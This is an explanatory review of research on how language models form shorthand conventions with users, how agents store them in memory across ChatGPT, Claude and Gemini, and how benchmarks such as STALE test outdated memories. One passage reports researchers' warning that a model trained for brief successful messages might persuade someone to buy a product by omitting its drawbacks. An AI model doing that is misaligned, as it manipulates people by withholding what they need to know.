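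Ana also works mostly with documents, so an agent's trouble with odd pictures may matter less to her. But Zeng and colleagues cite a text-only study by Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) in which models still didn't develop concise expressions on their own. Ana mainly needs the agent to understand her short phrases, though, and the models in Hua and Artzi (2024) could often do that as matchers. She can also tell the agent what "the short deck" means, which is much easier to put into words than the shape of a tangram.

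## Can models be trained to form conventions?

In Jones and colleagues' game, GPT-5 wrote messages as short as a person's when given the right instructions, but people still misunderstood it. Wang and colleagues suggest that models write at length because developers usually tune them to succeed at a task, not to do it efficiently. If so, different training might help, and three research teams have tried it. Two trained a model in advance to form conventions with anyone it talks to, and the third built a model that keeps learning during the conversation.

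### Learning from television scripts

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) uses examples from television scripts in which characters shorten how they refer to something. In one script, a radio host mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade" and soon afterwards just "the parade". The researchers found these examples by running 2,000 scripts through software that links phrases referring to the same thing, then keeping the cases in which a later phrase was shorter than the first.

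They turned these cases into preference pairs. Each pair consists of a stretch of conversation $x$ and two continuations: $y_w$, which training should make more likely, and $y_l$, which it should make less likely. The continuations differ only in how they refer to a particular thing. In 11,106 pairs, the character has mentioned it before, so "see you at the parade" is $y_w$ and the version with the full name is $y_l$. In another 10,135 pairs, the character is mentioning it for the first time, so the version with the full name is $y_w$.

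The first-mention pairs teach the model to use a short form only after a longer one. Without them, every example would favour the shorter phrase, and the model might just learn to be brief. It could then talk about "the parade" to someone who hadn't been told about any parade, as an agent might write "the short deck" to Ben.

The researchers also added a special marker that the model has to write just before it mentions something again. The model thus has to classify the thing as old or new before it chooses the words. A first stage of training taught it where to put the marker, with a penalty for changing the rest of its output. The second stage used the preference pairs and minimised

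$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma\big(r(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(r(y_l)\big), \qquad r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model would continue $x$ with $y$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the model in training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred continuation becomes more likely than it was originally, and when the rejected one becomes less likely. A more common method uses only the gap between these two changes, so it can make both continuations less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. This tends to happen when the continuations differ by only a phrase.

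Hua and colleagues then tested the models on a word game unlike television dialogue. As director, the model saw the names of four similar items, such as a laundry basket, a dustpan, a kitchen broom and a cleaning bucket, and had to describe one without using any of the words in those names. GPT-4o-mini was the matcher, and each item came up six times. The original models often wrote longer messages as the game went on. After training, Google's Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Meta's Llama by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. The matcher also became more accurate during these games, and ended up about as accurate as it was with the original models' longer messages.

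Human directors who formed conventions got their descriptions down to 17.3 characters. That figure excludes the 35.5% who kept changing their descriptions. The researchers think these directors had misread the instructions, but that may not be the only reason, because 9 of 30 human directors in a later experiment with photographs also kept changing theirs, as did 6 of 12 with tangrams.

In a second test, the models had to complete an assistant's replies in conversations about official documents. For example, a user asks how big an "official registered dealer sign" must be, and a good reply refers to it as "your sign". GPT-4o judged which of two replies referred to things more concisely:

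| Model | Trained version more concise | Original more concise | Tie | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 121 | 45 | 299 | 16 |
| Llama | 135 | 46 | 291 | 9 |

However, all 481 test cases came from places where the human assistant had shortened a phrase by at least two words, so a model that shortened everything would also do well. Nobody checked whether the user would have understood. The test can also mislead. A variant of Gemma that had the preference training but neither the marker nor the first stage scored slightly better than the full method on the documents, but its messages in the word game got longer.

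The training did little harm to the models' other abilities. On a general benchmark, Gemma gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.8. For comparison, a version of Llama that Nvidia had tuned for mathematics and reasoning lost 6.3.

A script contains what the characters said, but not how much effort a phrase saved or whether a real listener would have understood it. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their models learn the pattern without weighing the effort saved against the risk of being misunderstood. A typical failure was a message that described the item accurately but not specifically enough to identify it.

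### Rewarding short descriptions that work

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, by Vaduguru and colleagues, puts the listener back in. The researchers had two models play the reference game with each other, and used the results to train the director. Each turn had four steps:

1. The director model saw four pictures and the history of the game, and wrote four alternative descriptions of the target.
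2. The matcher model chose a picture for each description.
3. The researchers took the shortest description that had led to the right choice, and marked it as better than every description that was longer or had led to a wrong choice.
4. They added one of the four descriptions, picked at random, to the history, together with the matcher's choice.

Suppose the target is a photograph of a dog on a beach, and the other three pictures also show dogs. The director might produce these descriptions (the example is made up):

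| Description | Words | Matcher's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | Wrong |
| "brown dog" | 2 | Wrong |
| "dog on the beach" | 4 | Right |
| "brown dog running on the beach" | 6 | Right |

Under the researchers' rule, "dog on the beach" ranks above the other three descriptions. If only success counted, the two longer descriptions would tie for first, so training wouldn't push the model to drop "brown" and "running". If only brevity counted, "dog" would rank first.

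The rule can lead to conventions even though it never compares a description with earlier ones of the same picture, because the matcher model also receives the history. "Beach" might fail in the first round but work in the third, after the matcher has learned which picture "dog on the beach" refers to. The shortest description that works therefore tends to get shorter during the game. Like Hua and colleagues' first-mention pairs, the rule also discourages labels that come too early, since these usually fail.

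Vaduguru and colleagues trained Gemma this way on 500 simulated games with photographs and 400 with tangrams, then had it direct people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its human matchers' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last round, people were also choosing 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams.

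People would have sped up anyway as they got used to the pictures. But in the last round they responded faster to this model than to the untrained ones or to one trained on success alone. Some of the time saved was probably reading time, since the messages were shorter. After the games with photographs, people expressed no clear preference between the models, so the time saved may not have mattered much to them.

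The researchers also trained models on each half of the rule separately. With success alone, the director led people to the right picture more often than the model trained on both, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% during the game. It had learned that repeating a successful description works, and had no reason to cut it. With brevity alone, the matcher did little better than guessing among the four photographs. (GPT-5-mini was the matcher in that test, so we don't know how people would have done.)

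Using the rule in Ana's office would require a definition of success. If the agent counts a message as successful whenever Ana accepts it, the shortest successful message may leave out something she needed to know. Vaduguru and colleagues warn of this themselves, giving the example of a model that persuades someone to buy a product by not mentioning its drawbacks. The reference game avoids the problem because the matcher has only one thing to find out.

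### Learning during the conversation

Both of these methods keep the model's weights fixed after training. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, instead changed the weights after every turn of the game. Their model was a network that captions photographs, much smaller and simpler than today's language models.

They based it on the same idea as the hierarchical model of partners and populations. The network's original weights $\Theta$ represent how people in general describe pictures, and its current weights $\theta$ represent how this partner does. After a partner uses the description $u$ for the picture $o$, the network takes six small steps that increase

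$$\log P_\theta(u \mid o) \;+\; 0.1 \log P_\theta(o \mid u) \;-\; 0.5\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\Theta \,\|\, P_\theta\big)$$

The first term makes the description more likely for that picture. The second makes the picture a more likely choice, given the description, than the others on the screen. The third is a penalty that grows as the network's captions for unrelated photographs drift away from the original ones, and so plays the part of a prior. (The full method also retrains on earlier turns of the game, so that the latest one doesn't crowd them out.)

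In the main experiment, 57 people directed the network through 24 turns with four very similar photographs. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, compared with 25% for guessing. To test whether the directors were adapting to the network instead, the researchers replayed the same messages to a copy with fixed weights. The copy's accuracy stayed only slightly above chance throughout.

The network could also be the director. After each success, it learned from the whole description and from the shorter phrases inside it, so "a living room filled with lots of furniture" became "living room". In simulations, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues replaced this step with a simple penalty on length, and the same description became "a living". Brevity alone failed here too, because the penalty removed words from the end whether or not they identified the picture.

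Changing the weights to learn one person's descriptions can make the network worse at interpreting everyone else's, because everything it does depends on the same weights. Accuracy on other people's descriptions of other photographs fell by 10% without the third term and by 2% with it.

### Keeping partners apart

The three methods put a convention in different places, which affects how easily an agent can keep Ana's meanings away from Ben:

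| | Hua and colleagues | Vaduguru and colleagues | Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training examples | Television scripts | Simulated games | The current partner |
| Weights change | Once, before use | Once, before use | After every turn |
| Location of a particular label | The context | The context | The weights |

With the first two methods, every user gets the same weights, which encode a general tendency to shorten but no individual user's labels. If Ben starts with an empty context, the model has none of Ana's labels to use with him. However, the agent has to supply the relevant history with every request.

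The model also has to track which people share the history it is reading. Hua and colleagues' marker depends on whether the text has already mentioned something, and their method, as they describe it, doesn't check whether the current listener was present for that mention. If Ben joins a thread in which Ana has been discussing "the short deck", the phrase will count as already mentioned, even though it is new to him.

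An agent whose weights change during the conversation needs a separate set for each user. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues considered only one partner at a time and started each new game from the original weights, which amounts to no pooling. Using Ana's adapted weights for everyone would be close to full pooling. The researchers' penalty on drift protects descriptions of unrelated pictures, but it wouldn't solve the difficult case, where Ben uses Ana's exact words to mean something else.

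Today's models are too large to copy for each user, so developers usually keep the main weights fixed and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each person. In *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a second network produces an updated adapter from each new batch of a user's interactions, without reprocessing the older ones. The tests used tasks such as writing reviews in a user's style, so the results concern preferences more than conventions.

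Adapters can also affect how a model handles text unrelated to their training. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) trained adapters on individual users' personal facts and found that a small model's prediction error on unrelated text more than tripled, though stronger models showed little visible damage. Two users' adapters also interfere with each other when both are active in the same model.

Li's alternative is a table inside the model, with entries that take effect only when certain words appear in the text. Several users can share one table if their entries respond to different words, but a convention often gives a private meaning to words other people also use. The words alone determine which entry the model reads, so Ana's and Ben's meanings of "the short deck" would need the same entry. Li also describes loading each user's entries separately for each request, which would avoid the conflict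 as long as the agent knows who is asking.

### What the tests leave out

None of the three teams tested what happens when a partner returns after several days. Each game took place in one sitting of 20 or 24 turns. For the two methods that rely on context, a return would mostly test whether the agent had saved the right history. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues could have saved the adapted weights and reloaded them a week later, but they don't report doing so.

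None of them tested a change of partner either. The closest is the check for damage to other people's descriptions, but that used recorded messages about different photographs. A proper test would have the model settle on labels with one person, then play with a second person using the same pictures. The model should go back to fuller descriptions with the newcomer and return to the short labels when the first partner came back, as the human pairs in Stellmann and Brennan's experiment did.

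The teams also didn't show the final short descriptions to people who had missed the earlier rounds. Some of these descriptions might have worked just as well with a stranger. Gemma, for instance, ended one game by calling a set of dishes "the plates and cups", which anyone would understand. Wang and colleagues' comparison of real and artificial pairs could help separate private labels from descriptions that are just short and clear. As they point out, a lack of pressure to be brief doesn't explain why GPT-5's wording was no closer to its own partner's than to a stranger's. Training a model to be brief might therefore shorten its descriptions without making them partner-specific.

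The role the model plays in these tests also matters for an agent like Ana's, which is more often the matcher. Jones and colleagues note that in Vaduguru and colleagues' experiments with people, the model always described and the person always chose. The trained model was also always the director in Hua and colleagues' game. Only Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues tested a trained model with people in both roles.

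Finally, no test required a model to give up a convention. The pictures and the right answers stayed the same throughout each game, so a label that had worked never became wrong. In Vaduguru and colleagues' training, the history can include descriptions that the matcher misunderstood, and the model could learn from these failures to try something else. Hua and colleagues' pairs might make the problem worse, because they always favour the shorter phrase for something already mentioned. But the researchers acknowledge that a speaker sometimes needs to return to a longer description when the listener is confused. The agent would need to return to a longer description if Ana started a second short deck.

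## How does an agent carry a convention from one session to the next?

An agent with persistent memory can save "the short deck" as a note for later sessions. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) describes four steps that most memory systems share: capture, storage, retrieval and maintenance, which includes consolidation. The model then has to use the retrieved note. Ana's phrase can lose part of its meaning at any of these steps.

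### Noticing the convention and writing it down

The agent's task is easiest when Ana asks it to remember what she means. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on requests like this. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, the feature needed a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July".

Ana gave no such cue when she deleted some slides and called what was left "the short deck". Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, distinguish explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which an agent must infer from what users do. They note that explicit preferences are informative but sparse. The same is probably true of explicit conventions, since people rarely announce that they are making one.

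On the first day, Ana has used a phrase only once, for one file, so there is no convention yet to notice. The evidence that the phrase has a settled meaning comes when she uses it again and the agent's slides suit her, which may happen weeks later in another conversation. A system that takes notes only during a conversation, and only from that conversation, could miss the connection. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also had a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that draws on many conversations together.

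Suppose the system does make the connection and writes the note "Short deck: 5 slides, no financials". The note doesn't show who came up with the phrase, which matters because people readily adopt a computer's words. It also doesn't show how she reacted to the slides. The note would be the same whether she had written "perfect, exactly that" or "fine, no time to change it".

### Five ways to store it

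Memory systems differ in how much of the original exchange they keep. Many products combine several of these designs:

| Design | What it might hold about "the short deck" |
|---|---|
| Raw history with search | Both conversations, word for word |
| Extracted facts | "Short deck: 5 slides, no financials" |
| Rewritten profile | A sentence about presentations in a summary of Ana's work |
| Time-stamped graph | Links between Ana, the phrase and its meaning, with the dates when each link held |
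| Instruction file | A definition that Ana wrote herself |

Claude's chat search was a clear example of the first design when the software developer Simon Willison examined it in 2025. The model had one tool to search old conversations and another to fetch recent ones, with no summaries or profiles. This design keeps everything Ana and the agent wrote, but the agent has to find the right passage and work out its meaning again each time. Many systems search by similarity of meaning, so in Rijo's example, a search for "budget pacing" finds a note about "daily spend limits". Such a search is less helpful with a private phrase like "the short deck". It may bring up every brief presentation Ana has made and miss the messages in which she cut the slides, because she hadn't named the result yet.

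Extracted facts are shorter and easier to search, but the system has to classify each one. Rijo describes a service from the internet company Cloudflare that sorts memories into facts, events, instructions and tasks. Amazon's service has separate methods for facts, preferences, summaries and episodes. Neither list includes conventions, so "the short deck" might be stored as a preference, and the agent might then apply it to everything. Amazon's service also deletes the raw conversation after 30 days by default, so the agent may still have the extracted fact but be unable to check it against the source.

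A graph can keep an old meaning when a new one replaces it. If Ana starts using "the short deck" for a board presentation, the system can put an end date on the old link and add a new link. The old meaning would still be available if she went back to it, as Ibarra and Tanenhaus's toy builders went back to "the wrench". But something still has to detect that the meaning has changed.

Ana can control the wording of a definition by writing it in an instruction file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads files named CLAUDE.md at the start of a session from locations for the user, the project and the whole organisation. The location roughly determines where a definition applies, so if Ana put hers in the project's file, Ben would get it too. She would also have to keep it up to date herself, which would be a lot of work for every piece of office shorthand.

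### Finding the note and using it

A stored note is useless if the agent doesn't look for it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context is likely to improve the answer. A request about "my photography setup" clearly calls for a search. The need is harder to recognize in "Make the short deck", because the model could make a reasonable short deck without any notes. If nobody has mentioned a deck in this conversation, the word "the" is the best clue that the model should search.

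Even when the software finds the note, the model can apply it in the wrong situation. The note "Short deck: 5 slides, no financials" doesn't mention the sales team, so the agent could also leave the financials out of a short presentation for the board.

### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember users

ChatGPT now relies mainly on a summary that a process called "dreaming" keeps rewriting, though some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. It can also draw on past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a memory summary, but OpenAI warns that it is high-level and may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

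ChatGPT sometimes shows a list called Sources below a reply, with the past chats, saved memories or files that contributed to it. This could help Ana check where the agent got its idea of "the short deck", although OpenAI says the list may not include every factor. If Ana deletes a chat, a memory saved from it can remain without its source. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less, but the original chat stays.

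According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can search a user's earlier conversations when asked, and can use memory to carry context into new chats and into tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In July 2026, Anthropic listed search as available only on paid plans. By August, it had moved users to a new version of memory and was letting them export the old version until September 9.

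The old version of Claude's memory was a summary of the user's chats, refreshed every 24 hours, according to third-party notes on mythos.one. The new version consists of separate entries that Claude writes and updates during a conversation, and each project has its own memory. If that description is right, Anthropic has moved from a summary to separate entries while OpenAI has moved the opposite way, so current products don't show which design works better.

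Gemini users can save information themselves, such as "Remember that I don't own a car" (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Gemini also learns from past chats, and in November 2026 Google began rolling out a page where users can see what it has learned. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found that the page sorts details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or delete these details and see a history of changes, which would let Ana see when a note about her had changed. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge also got it to work on a free account outside the country.

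People who change assistants can also transfer what the old one remembers about them. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) announced an import tool for Gemini in March. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it knows about her, and she pastes that summary into Gemini. If the old assistant already worked from a summary, Gemini receives a summary of a summary. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a record contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

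Gemini also accepts a user's full chat history as a file of up to 5 GB. This is the safer choice for "the short deck", because the conversations would still contain Ana's own words. But neither kind of import works with a work account, so she might have to explain the phrase again.

### How rewriting can damage a memory

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when a model repeatedly consolidates its notes. Their agents solved puzzles, used a simulated online shop and did household tasks in a text-based world. A language model turned records of earlier attempts into written lessons, which the agents used on later tasks.

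In the most striking test, the researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons based on the correct solutions to these same puzzles. When it consolidated all the solutions in one go, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it was down to about 54% by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but the results show that this is the share it still solved.)

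Some decline was to be expected because the researchers had chosen puzzles on which the model had just done well. But that can't explain why updating after each puzzle did so much worse than consolidating everything together, since the puzzles were the same. In a larger test, repeated consolidation also lowered scores. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time without memory, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation, and 38.5% after ten.

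Zhang and colleagues then varied how GPT-5.4 could update its notes, to see which part of the process did the damage:

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but didn't edit them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records instead of notes | 76.6% |

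The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but its figures suggest that the influence of old notes on new ones matters at least as much. Stopping the model from rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding its old notes as well gained another 20. Even then, the notes were less useful than the records they came from, so the model must have lost useful information when it first summarised those records.

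The lessons went wrong in recognisable ways. The model combined puzzles that needed different solutions, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the household tasks, for example, lessons could carry over wrongly between putting an object somewhere and cleaning it first. Something similar could happen to Ana's phrase over three updates (this example is made up):

1. "For the sales team, 'the short deck' means five slides without financial figures, which finance presents."
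2. "Ana likes short decks without financial figures."
3. "Ana prefers concise documents and avoids financial detail."

Each version is a plausible summary of the one before, but the second turns a convention into a preference, and the third no longer contains the phrase.

This evidence about conventions is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues studied lessons about how to do a task. A short definition may survive rewriting better than a strategy for solving puzzles. But the model in their study had correct solutions to learn from, while Ana's agent has to guess from her reactions whether it understood her.

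### Why agents still need to consolidate

Keeping everything gets harder the longer Ana works with the agent. Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping raw records won't work in the long term, because the records grow without limit. Even notes can take up too much space. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to its own notes.

Consolidation can also reveal patterns that no single conversation contains. Ana may always settle the length of a presentation before its contents without ever saying so. A search of her messages would then find no statement of this habit, so the agent would have to compare many conversations and write the pattern down.

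In Zhang and colleagues' tests, consolidation often helped at first. When agents managed their own memories, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. GLM 5.2 rose from 22% to 44% but then lost the whole gain. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and ended at 68%. In seven comparisons on two other sets of tasks, consolidated lessons scored best twice and less processed records five times.

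OpenAI's results are more encouraging. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that from 2025 to 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following of preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they compare successive versions of ChatGPT's memory. They show that its consolidation has improved, but not that it works better than a good search of the original conversations.

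IT之家's *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the new system needs a fifth of the computing power, presumably compared with the previous version. That makes it easier to offer consolidation to hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't show whether storing and searching their chats would take more computing power than consolidating them.

An agent can keep the original exchange and also write a summary that points to it. Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate a record. The agents mostly kept the records, and generally did better than agents that had to consolidate at every step. Agents that could only keep or delete records did about as well as those that could also consolidate, so the summaries added little in these tests.

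### What a record of "the short deck" should contain

A usable record needs enough of the original exchange for the agent to tell when the phrase applies and how far to trust it. For Ana, it might look like this (the dates are made up):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phrase | "the short deck" |
| Meaning | Five slides from the quarterly presentation, without financial figures |
| Reason | A colleague from finance presents the figures separately |
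| Partners | Ana and the agent; Ben took no part |
| Task | Quarterly presentation to the sales team |
| Who proposed it | Ana, after cutting down the agent's nine slides |
| Evidence of acceptance | She sent the second set unchanged, without comment |
| Dates | First used 13 April, last used 13 July |
| Earlier meanings | None |
| Source | Links to both conversations |

The reason is the field that systems are perhaps most likely to drop, since the agent can make the slides without it. It is also what would tell the agent to ask about the figures if the finance colleague left. (Whether agents can detect such changes is the subject of the next section.)

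Software can fill in the dates and links, and usually the names. A model has to judge who proposed the phrase and whether Ana accepted it. It may judge wrongly, so it is better to record what she did than to write "confirmed".

The agent doesn't always need the whole record. If Ana asks for "the short deck" for another sales presentation, one line in the context giving the phrase, its meaning and the task is enough. If she asks for it for a board meeting, the agent can see that the task is different and open the rest of the record.

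## Can an agent tell when what it remembers has gone out of date?

Once the finance colleague has left and Ana presents the figures herself, the agent's note that "the short deck" contains no financial figures is out of date. The note may be only a week old, so an agent that only trusts evidence less as it ages would still act on it. The agent has to notice the change from what Ana writes, which is much easier with some messages than with others.

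### How news of a change arrives

Ana might correct the agent outright by saying, "From now on, put the figures in the short deck." *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) calls this an explicit revision. The user either signals the change with a phrase such as "ignore the previous requirement" or gives a new value that is incompatible with the old one.

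People often don't announce a change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that a user only implies. In a Type I conflict, the new remark concerns the same matter as the earlier one. For example, a user who said she lived in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland, but never says she has left Seattle. In a Type II conflict, the new remark concerns something else, and the agent has to infer how it affects the earlier one. For example, a user who cycles to work says he has broken his leg, and the agent has to infer that he won't be cycling for a while, even though he doesn't mention his commute.

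| Kind of change | Example about a fact | What Ana might write |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | "I moved out of Seattle" | "Put the figures in the short deck from now on" |
| Implied, same matter (Type I) | A new lease in Portland | "Move the revenue slide to the end of the short deck" |
| Implied, knock-on (Type II) | A broken leg and a cycling commute | "I need a card for our finance colleague's farewell" |

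More formally, let $m_o$ be the old message, which supports a belief $v_o(a)$ about some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how he commutes. A new message $m_n$ creates an implicit conflict if

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

and no message since $m_o$, including $m_n$ itself, has openly denied or corrected the belief. The symbol $\models_{\mathcal{K}}$ means "implies, given general knowledge $\mathcal{K}$". For the cyclist, $\mathcal{K}$ includes the fact that people can't ride a bicycle with a broken leg.

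*StaleBench* (2026) points out that a system can overwrite an old fact with a new one only if it can tell that the two statements are about the same thing, so even an explicit correction can fail. If Ana writes "put the figures back in the Monday slides", a system that filed its earlier note under "short deck" may store a second note instead of replacing the first.

Where that connection is clear, ordinary storage seems to be enough. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues found that *TRACE*, which checks an agent's old memories when the agent rejoins a team of other agents, brought no consistent improvement on tasks with explicit replacements. (It is unrelated to the work of the same name that mentions tangrams.)

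### The STALE benchmark

Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios to test implied changes, 200 of each type. Language models wrote the old and new remarks from a list of 104 everyday attributes, such as commute, health and possessions, and the researchers reviewed and edited the remarks. They placed each scenario's two remarks in separate short conversations, then mixed these with unrelated ones to make a history of 50 conversations and about 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

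They asked three questions about each scenario, which for the cyclist would be:

- **State resolution:** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **Premise resistance:** Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- **Implicit policy adaptation:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The first question is directly about the old state. The maintenance question is worded as if the old state still held, and a good reply challenges that assumption. The request for a commute plan mentions neither the bike nor the leg, so the model has to take the change into account without being reminded of it.

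| System | Same matter: direct | Same matter: old state assumed | Same matter: unprompted | Knock-on: direct | Knock-on: old state assumed | Knock-on: unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 10% | 42.5% | 21% | 9% | 36.5% | 28.3% |
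| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% | 78% | 32% | 89% | 75% | 43% | 68.0% |

(The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code page, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, covered below.)

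Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, recognised 92% of same-matter changes when asked directly but challenged only 30% of the questions that assumed the old state. So it often accepted an outdated premise even though it had the information needed to reject it. Some of these failures are debatable, since a person with a broken leg might still want his bicycle maintained. But debatable questions can't explain why the other models hardly ever challenged the premise.

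Knock-on changes were harder for nearly every system. Some require a bold inference. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in her boot during relentless dry heat. The system is meant to conclude that she no longer lives in Portland, but she could also be on holiday.

Another language model marked the answers. It agreed with human markers on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and most of its mistakes were rejecting good answers. A bigger concern is that every scenario contains a change, so the scores don't count false alarms. A reply to the direct question passes if it recognises that the old information may no longer hold, so an agent that treated every memory as possibly out of date would do well on that question.

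Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 date from early 2026, and newer models may do better. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the full benchmark, giving it selected passages from each history. The model scored 39.5%, and it resisted the old premise in 21.5% of same-matter cases and 12.5% of knock-on cases. The search that selected the passages found both the old and the new remark only 58% of the time, so missing evidence accounts for part of the low score.

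### Storing a change without acting on it

To see where a memory system goes wrong, Chao and colleagues traced the steps LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested, took when a new remark arrived. LightMem first looked up similar stored entries. The top three included the old remark in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

Old and new entries then sat side by side until somebody asked a question:

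| Question | New evidence among the 20 entries retrieved | Old entry ranked first | Wrong answer despite new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Old state assumed | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Unprompted | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

The direct question and the question that assumes the old state both mention the old situation, so a similarity search tends to rank the old entry first. Ranking can't be the whole problem, because the old entry came first only a quarter of the time for unprompted requests, and LightMem still gave the wrong answer in most cases where it had retrieved the new evidence.

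In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem answered correctly when asked whether she still lived in Seattle. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it began with advice about Seattle. Its memory search for that request ranked the old entry first and the best entry about Austin tenth.

LightMem ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, which probably worsened its results. But stronger models with the whole history in their context also recognised changes more often than they acted on them. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of same-matter changes and applied 39% of them unprompted.

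Chao and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention of two Qwen models. Attention is how heavily a model weighs each part of the text as it processes another part. The models gave little weight to the old conversation while processing the new one, so there was little sign that they had reconciled the two before the question came. On unprompted requests, the models tended to give relatively more weight to the new conversation when they answered correctly. These are correlations in small samples (at most 20 cases per group), and attention doesn't fully determine what a model writes.

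Ana's agent could fail in the same way. It might store "finance colleague left in September" next to "short deck: 5 slides, no financials". It could then correctly tell her, if she asked, that the colleague has left, but still leave the figures out of her slides the next morning. She might not see why. Twelve developers in *MemoSync* (2026) reported that they couldn't tell which memory an agent was following as it worked, so an outdated one could take effect before they could stop it.

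### Judging old records when new evidence arrives

CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues built as a prototype, deals with old records as soon as new information comes in:

1. It picks out statements about the user's current situation and files each one under a slot, such as "current commute mode", within one of ten broad areas of life.
2. It gathers old records that the news might affect. These come from the areas that the news directly concerns and from areas it could plausibly reach, so an injury leads to a search of the records on transport. A limited search of everything else follows.
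3. A language model decides whether each old record still holds, is stale, has a replacement, or leaves the current state unknown.
4. When the user next asks for something, CUPMEM answers from the active records and treats stale ones as history. If the question assumes a stale record, CUPMEM blocks the assumption.

The "unknown" label would suit Ana's case. The farewell card suggests that the arrangement with the finance colleague has ended, but it doesn't show what Ana wants in the slides now.

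With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. It resisted outdated premises far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring 78% and 75% against Gemini's 30% and 14%. But it was worse at applying a change unprompted, scoring 32% on same-matter changes and 43% on knock-on ones, against Gemini's 71% and 55%. An agent with correct records can evidently still fail to act on them. However, this compares a weak model with a good memory system to a much stronger model without one.

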